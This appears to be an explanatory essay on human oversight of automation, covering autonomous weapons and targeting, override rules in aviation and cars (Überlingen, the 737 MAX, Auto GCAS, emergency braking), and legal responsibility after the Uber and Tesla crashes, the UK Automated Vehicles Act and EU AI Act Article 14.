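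Claims that drones choose their own targets are hard to verify. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as an autonomous weapon that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. But the V2U has a two-way link over mobile phone networks, according to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*. An operator could use it to choose or confirm a target, though the drone may still be able to attack without the link. The hardware shows that the V2U can recognise objects by itself, but not how Russian units use it on a given mission.

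The evidence is stronger for an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about six Molniya drones towards a petrol station, and one drone killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers. The computer from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read which kinds of object its software had been trained to attack. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

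This is good evidence that nobody controlled the drone at the end of its flight, but it is less clear whether the drone selected its own target. According to Meduza, an operator programs such a drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks an object there, such as the propane tanks. According to Hindustan Times, operators sent this drone to an area without designating a target. If the operators chose the station, the software arguably chose only the point of impact, and the drone might count as semi-autonomous. If the drone was free to attack anything it recognised, it was autonomous.

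The drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building, near people sheltering there. The deaths therefore resulted both from poor aim and from people's decision to target a petrol station in a city.

Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

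### Approving names from a list

The most disputed case of a person approving targets involves ordinary bombs. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

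If these accounts are right, the approval step would have missed most of the system's errors, because most people it wrongly marked would also have been men and so would have passed a check that the target was male. At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this description. The military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The officers' accounts are detailed and come from several people, but outsiders cannot check them against the military's records. The verification requirement also does not show how long analysts actually spent verifying targets.

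The Pentagon's classes would not have covered this problem because they apply to weapons. An aircraft that bombs an address given by an officer has no autonomy in selecting it, even if the officer accepted the address from software without checking it. Just Security raises a similar concern about future networks of weapons, in which most of the autonomy may be in the software that connects them. A rule for such networks would have to cover how targets get on the list as well as who releases the bomb. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target may see much less evidence than the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions with the X-ray in front of them.

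### What a weapon can do and what policy allows

Weapons that can choose targets by themselves have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could detect and attack enemy radars, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Armies may also use a weapon that could be autonomous as a semi-autonomous one. The American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks. It has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. But its chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius identifies a possible target, a person makes the final decision.

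A 2021 United Nations report described Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators, which led some analysts to call the drone autonomous. STM, its Turkish maker, disputes this and says that a human operator fully controls the drone's strike missions.

An army can easily remove a limit on a weapon's autonomy that exists only in policy, and outsiders may not be able to tell that it has. A drone that completes an attack on a target its operator chose can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own target. An uncrewed jet that Anduril is building for the US Air Force has switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in mid-flight. A physical limit, such as a launcher that cannot fire until someone turns a key, is more reliable, but it is little use on a drone that has to work without a radio link.

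Just Security takes the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and reports no evidence that it has deployed one. The claim may well be true, but the directive is weak support for it, because the directive sets out how officials can approve such weapons and does not require them to publish their decisions.

### Speed, jamming and numbers

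The military case for autonomous weapons is that human approval is not always practical. An incoming missile may leave too little time for it, jamming can prevent a weapon from receiving it, and an army that launches thousands of cheap drones may not have enough people to choose every target. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so an army that cannot use them under jamming is at a serious disadvantage. A drone without a control link also doesn't reveal its operator's position.

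These arguments justify less autonomy than they first seem to. The need for speed is a strong reason to let a ship's defences fire at a missile automatically, but a poor reason to let a drone choose among parked vehicles. Jamming justifies software that keeps tracking a target after the link fails, since the operator can often choose the target before then. It justifies letting the weapon select its own target only when the target is too far inside the jammed area for the operator to see in advance, or moves before the weapon arrives. When numbers are large, an operator can select a group of targets in one decision, much as the commander of DARPA's swarm directed robots in groups.

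Opponents mainly doubt that software can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Recognising a tank is relatively easy, but the law of war also requires attackers to spare soldiers who surrender and to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The same tank may be a lawful target in a field but not beside a crowded hospital. A commander can make some of these judgments before launch, but they go out of date as people move.

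People also make mistakes when choosing targets. A strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Some targeting experts think more automation could help prevent such mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This is a good use of software because it adds evidence the approver might lack, and an unnecessary warning takes only some time to review.

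Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict. If a person fires at a neighbouring country's aircraft by mistake, a commander may be able to stop the next shot, but if both sides have weapons that respond automatically, they could exchange several attacks before anyone understands what started them. No experiment or past war gives a useful estimate of how likely this is, but it is a reason to be more cautious with autonomous weapons near a tense border than in the middle of an ocean.

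### American policy in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished document, reported that a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

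The first phrase describes a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which would turn many operators from approvers into monitors. The evidence on monitoring gives little reason to expect them to catch rare errors, particularly if the purpose is to act faster than people can. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It describes possible developments and does not approve any weapon.

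A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The Pentagon's directive requires neither, so the official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive.

The rule may soon change. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. It is not clear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. In October, Hindustan Times still described the existing definition of an autonomous weapon as current. Just Security hoped that the new version would specify how narrowly an operator must define a target group, which would help with the case of the scattered tanks.

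Congress may set its own rules. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's vote does not make them law.

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to make their models available for "all lawful purposes", which could include autonomous weapons because the Pentagon's directive permits them after review. Anthropic, an AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, tried to use its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A contractual limit would remain even if the Pentagon rewrote its directive, but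 it would also give a private company a say in how the armed forces fight. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's method, but it leaves Amodei's concern about reliability unresolved.

Someone also has to check that weapons meet the rules. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six had found risks in using their projects in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The directive requires a monitoring regime to be in place before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the answers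 do not prove that anyone broke this rule. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and that officials did not expect to fill the rest.

The Pentagon is expanding the organisations that will use these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's target date to begin operating is 1 October 2027. The plan also called for the services to receive directions on robotics careers by 4 December 2026. Specialist careers could give operators more practice than a short course. Vincent writes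 that the command needs new legislation. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) says instead that the president can create it under existing law but may need Congress to grant its planned powers over budgets and purchasing.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In September 2026, they agreed on basic elements of a definition. The Outlook India article *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, which closely resembles the Pentagon's.

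Countries find it harder to agree on limits. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries at a conference that ended on 21 November wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The members agreed on a two-year process to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

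The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. This would still allow systems that shoot down missiles, where the case for speed is strongest. Verifying compliance is the harder problem, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see from the outside whether a drone's software waits for an operator to choose the target. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine this only after three people had died, and only because the attackers had left a computer unencrypted.

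## When the operator and the machine disagree

When an officer rejects a target on a machine's list, the disagreement ends there because no weapon has been launched yet. A conflict is harder to resolve when a person and a machine can both act, as when one is steering an aircraft up and the other is steering it down. There may be only seconds left, so someone has to decide in advance which of them prevails. A driverless car that can reject a path suggested by a remote assistant already follows such a rule.

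### Four possible rules

| Rule | What it assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person always prevails | The person knows more and has time to use that knowledge | A Level 2 car that stops steering at the driver's request |
| The machine always prevails | The software is right even in situations its designers did not foresee | An Airbus in normal flight, which limits how far a pilot can raise the nose |
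| The machine prevails in a defined danger zone | The machine is better at avoiding one hazard in the last seconds, and the person is better at everything else | Collision avoidance between airliners |
| The machine prevails unless the person insists | The machine is usually right, but a firm, deliberate response suggests that the person knows something it does not | Emergency braking that a driver can cancel with the accelerator |

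Being right more often is not enough to justify an override, because the two possible mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. Let p be the chance that the machine is right when the two disagree, M the harm if it is right but the person prevails, and F the harm if it is wrong but prevails anyway. Letting the machine prevail does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

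p > F / (F + M)

If a collision is 20 times as harmful as a needless stop, the machine should overrule the operator whenever its chance of being right is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the needless stop is 20 times as harmful as the collision, that chance has to be above about 95%.

These figures apply only to disagreements. Software that is right 99.9% of the time may still be wrong in most of its disagreements with an alert person, because the person will agree with it in the easy cases.

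### Two orders over Lake Constance

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns of other aircraft. If two aircraft get too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the two aircraft collided.

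| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot complies | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend |
| 33 | | A co-pilot points out the order to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
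| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice | |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 0 | Aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | Aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU thought it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS.

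The controller in Zurich was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left. After seeing the Tupolev begin to descend, he turned to a third aircraft. His radar screen could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision.

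The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS. But ICAO's training guidance from 1997 already told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted, as ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter to governments. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which Europe's air traffic agency, EUROCONTROL, was preparing when the aircraft collided, also described earlier cases in which controllers had contradicted TCAS.

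TCAS could reverse its orders during an encounter, but not while the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of the same altitude, as the two at Überlingen did while descending. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this as a flaw in the earlier software and a contributory factor in the accident. Even the best rule about whom to obey therefore depends on software that can handle someone breaking the rule.

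### The danger-zone rule

In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller told them. ICAO approved amended procedures to take effect in 2003. The UK CAA's current *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

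TCAS takes priority over the controller only while a resolution advisory is in effect. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots that they must obey the controller until TCAS issues one, because some had ignored instructions after only a traffic warning. Once the conflict is over, ICAO requires pilots to return promptly to the controller's instructions.

The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Controllers usually have no better basis either. According to FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS, and a pilot who looks out of the window may identify the wrong aircraft. TCAS also gives both crews compatible orders at the same moment, while the controller at Überlingen had instructed only one crew.

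Later incidents support the new rule. EUROCONTROL (2007) describes two airliners whose crews both followed TCAS against a controller's orders and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Learmount reports another case, in which a Boeing 767 pilot obeyed the controller instead and missed an Airbus by 400 feet. The encounters differed in other ways, so the distances are only an illustration.

Pilots do not always follow the rule. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious losses of separation in 2015 and put seven in the most severe class. In two of those seven, a crew had not followed a resolution advisory.

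### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software wrongly and repeatedly counteracted the pilots' inputs. Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had added the software, called MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor. The MAX has larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

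In its 2020 review of the aircraft, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, described how this went wrong:

1. One of the two angle sensors gave a falsely high reading.
2. MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down.
3. The pilot raised the nose with an electric trim switch and released the switch.
4. That release reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.
5. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position, until pulling on the control column could no longer counter it.

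In theory, pilots could override the system by recognising the fault and cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but four months later the second aircraft crashed. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have given crews a clue, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

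MCAS needed to act only when it was almost certainly right. Failing to act when needed would make the control column feel too light in a rare manoeuvre, while acting repeatedly without need could crash the aircraft, so F was far larger than M in the formula. But according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, Boeing's analysis had not classified an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so a single sensor was acceptable.

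Boeing's redesign made four main changes:

- **Sensors.** MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- **Repetition.** It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the trim switch no longer resets it.
- **Strength.** It must stop while pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.
- **Information.** The message about disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft.

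With two sensors, the MCAS software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is wrong, so it leaves control to the pilots. A sudden handover can be dangerous, as it was on Air France 447, but MCAS operates only when the pilots are already flying by hand, so they do not have to take over suddenly from the autopilot.

The FAA also required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is probably the most important change, because the original design relied on pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while counteracting its effects. The FAA had approved that design, so in 2020 it was partly judging its own work, and the Ethiopian investigation was still under way. However, aviation authorities from Europe, Canada and Brazil also helped evaluate the redesigned aircraft.

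### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness or lose track of which way is up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. In autumn 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a system to prevent such crashes (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

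The system, Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

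Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) covers the fourth confirmed case. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16, so it benefits from a high count, but an unconscious pilot in a dive could hardly have recovered unaided. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, though a dozen saves cannot confirm that figure.

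Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, with the system's purpose last. Interference matters because fighter pilots deliberately fly low, dive at targets and keep close formation, so a needless pull-up could ruin an attack or cause a collision with another aircraft. Pilots would also have good reason to switch off a system that often did this. The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft.

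Auto GCAS waits until a crash is almost certain. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the pilot's inaction is evidence that something is wrong. This makes the machine much more likely to be right in a disagreement than if it stepped in ten seconds earlier, but it also leaves less room for error if the machine's map or position is wrong.

F-16 designers also developed a recovery that pilots can trigger themselves when they know they are disoriented. The automatic version protects pilots who don't realize they are disoriented or cannot respond.

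### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking is by far the most common of these systems, and there is good evidence that it works. A partnership between carmakers and the US government compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) reports that cars with the system had 49% fewer crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

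Systems designed to detect pedestrians did much less, reducing single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 9%. A person is smaller than a car and can step out from behind an obstacle, which gives the software less time to react. The study analyzed about 2.1 million crashes, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*, but it is observational, so drivers of equipped cars may differ from other drivers in ways the researchers could not fully account for.

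Cars sometimes brake hard when nothing is in the way, which drivers call phantom braking. In 2022, the US car safety regulator opened an investigation into complaints about phantom braking in Honda's Accord and CR-V. A needless stop can cause the driver behind to run into the car. Crash statistics leave out the many false activations that only frighten people.

The formula justifies a fair number of needless stops because a collision is usually much worse. Not every false activation is acceptable, though. A brief jolt on a quiet street does little harm, but a full stop on a busy motorway may be as dangerous as the collision it was meant to prevent. Designers can reduce false activations by making the system brake later, as Uber did with its one-second pause, but the car then hits real obstacles at a higher speed.

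### When an override works

Each of the successful systems deals with one narrow hazard: another aircraft, the ground, or an obstacle ahead. This lets designers test most of the situations in which the machine will act. But MCAS also had a narrow purpose, so narrowness alone is not sufficient.

Reliable sensing matters at least as much. Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, which does not move, and TCAS receives altitude reports from both aircraft. The original MCAS could not distinguish a high angle of attack from a faulty sensor. The weaker results for pedestrians suggest that an override can be worth having for one hazard but much less effective for a similar one.

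The machine's action should also be brief, and any limit has to apply to the combined effect of repeated actions. Each MCAS command was brief, but nothing stopped repeated commands from adding up. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after its climb, so a mistake has less time to cause harm.

Everyone who can give orders needs to see what the machine is doing. Both crews at Überlingen heard their TCAS advisories, but the controller did not, and he learned nothing from the Boeing crew's radio call. The BFU recommended that TCAS send its advisories directly to controllers' equipment. That way, controllers would not depend on a busy pilot to report them.

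Finally, the operator needs a way to disengage the machine in the time available. The emergency procedure on the 737 MAX took too long because pilots first had to work out what was wrong. A driver who can cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator doesn't need to work that out first, but may press the wrong pedal in a panic.

These conditions come from a handful of systems, and nobody has compared them in an experiment. They also conflict, because making a system easier to disengage protects against faulty software but weakens the protection against human error. A sensible compromise is to let the operator cancel a single action with one simple movement, but require a more deliberate step to switch the system off.

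## Who answers for the outcome

Override rules determine whether the operator or the machine prevails while there is still time to act. If people die anyway, courts and the public have traditionally blamed whoever was at the controls. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, wording that has not changed for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying.

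It is fair to blame someone for an accident if they could have seen it coming and could have prevented it. Automation often reduces an operator's ability to do either. Engineers decide when the software brakes and when it prompts the operator to step in, while managers decide how many people watch it and for how long. An operator may be held as responsible as a driver would be, despite having much less control.

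### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the operator nearest to a failed system tends to absorb the blame for it, which protects the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. The control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level, and the operators relied on a misleading substitute. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Headlines still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

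Elish's best point is that regulators certify the autopilot without certifying the combination of pilot and autopilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected as designed, so by that standard only the crew could have failed.

She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take blame that belongs to others. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer.

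Elish wrote about public blame rather than legal liability. Two court cases that ended or reached a verdict after her article test whether the law treats operators the same way.

### The prosecution after Tempe

Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" in a short letter that gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the video of the crash probably did not show it accurately.

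In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the driver's lawyers argued in court that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that her own phone distracted her. Because she pleaded guilty, a jury did not have to resolve the disagreement.

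The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. But Uber had also given her the second operator's job of recording events on a tablet. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car.

The case fits Elish's argument in part. Vasquez had clear instructions and could brake, and she probably would have had enough time to prevent the crash if she had been watching, so she deserved some of the blame. But no criminal court considered Uber's part in the crash, though the NTSB had listed it among the contributing factors. It may be easier to prove negligence by one person looking at a phone than by a company whose managers made a series of poor decisions.

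However, blaming Vasquez did little to protect the technology. The NTSB published a detailed account of the software's failures, and Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests in the state. Uber also settled with the victim's family (Fortune, 2019).

### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can divide fault among several parties. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

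In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the estate and Angulo.

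Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla claims a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. That $42.6 million is Tesla's 33% share of the victims' losses, which come to about $129 million (42.6 / 0.33). A cap based on the full losses would be about $387 million and would not reduce the punitive damages.

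In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside and found that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where it argued in November 2026 that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

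The victims' side answers that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The experiments on complacency support part of this case, because they give a carmaker reason to expect that some drivers will stop watching the road. But drivers also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation, so the experiments can't show that Autopilot caused McGee to reach for his.

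*Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups told the court the verdict could discourage innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026). The lawyers' argument is stronger where a company could have made a safer design at little cost, such as one that monitors the driver more closely.

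If the verdict stands, it will be a counterexample to the idea that the operator takes all the blame, though the jury still held the driver twice as responsible as the company. The jury also decided after a full trial, more than six years after the accident, whereas Elish expects operators to take the blame mostly in the first days.

### Britain's answer for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each car that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company that answers for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. A regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault or withdraw its authorisation, but the company is not convicted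 of speeding in the user's place.

Users still have to be fit to drive and must take over when the car gives them proper notice. Once the notice period ends, they are legally responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the wheel. The length of that period matters because drivers can be slow to respond. The slowest driver in one simulator experiment needed nearly 26 seconds to take over.

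The licensed operator overseeing a trip with no user-in-charge is a company, not an individual worker, so the regulator can hold the company responsible for having too few remote assistants or responding too slowly.

The main advantage of this approach is that the company can fix a fault in every car it has sold, while punishing one driver leaves the software unchanged. But it would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Neither car would have qualified as self-driving, because Uber's was experimental and McGee's Tesla needed constant supervision, so both people would still have been drivers in law. For cars like McGee's, the more relevant part of the Act may be its ban on marketing that could make people wrongly think a car can safely drive itself without supervision.

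### Commanders and the law of war

Armed forces cannot pass responsibility for an attack to the company that made the weapon. Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. In 2019, the countries discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires the people who authorise or operate them to follow the law of war.

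A commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit, under a doctrine called command responsibility. This applies only if the commander knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

This doctrine doesn't fit autonomous weapons well, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. If a drone kills a family by mistake, prosecutors would have to show that a person committed a crime, for example by launching the drone into a crowded town knowing that the drone could not tell civilians from soldiers. If the commander had good reason to trust the drone and chose the area carefully, there may be no crime, although the state may still owe compensation.

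The same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions, so autonomy did not create this gap. Autonomy could widen the gap, though, because software can fail in ways that a commander cannot realistically predict. A commander who keeps using a weapon after several similar mistakes has a much weaker excuse.

People above the person who approves a target can also be legally responsible. If the disputed accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza are accurate, the officers who approved the names were responsible for checking them, but whoever set that pace limited how much they could check. Blaming only the officers would make them a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a system they had limited control over.

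### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those that governments and companies use for hiring, policing or deciding on welfare benefits. The systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to:

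- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The law also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

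These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 14 does not apply directly to most cars, trains, ships and aircraft, which have separate safety laws. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

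Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts its main duty on the company that builds the system, which is better than telling an operator to be careful. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty to remain aware of automation bias may achieve little, since training about the bias did not reduce errors of omission.

### Green's objection

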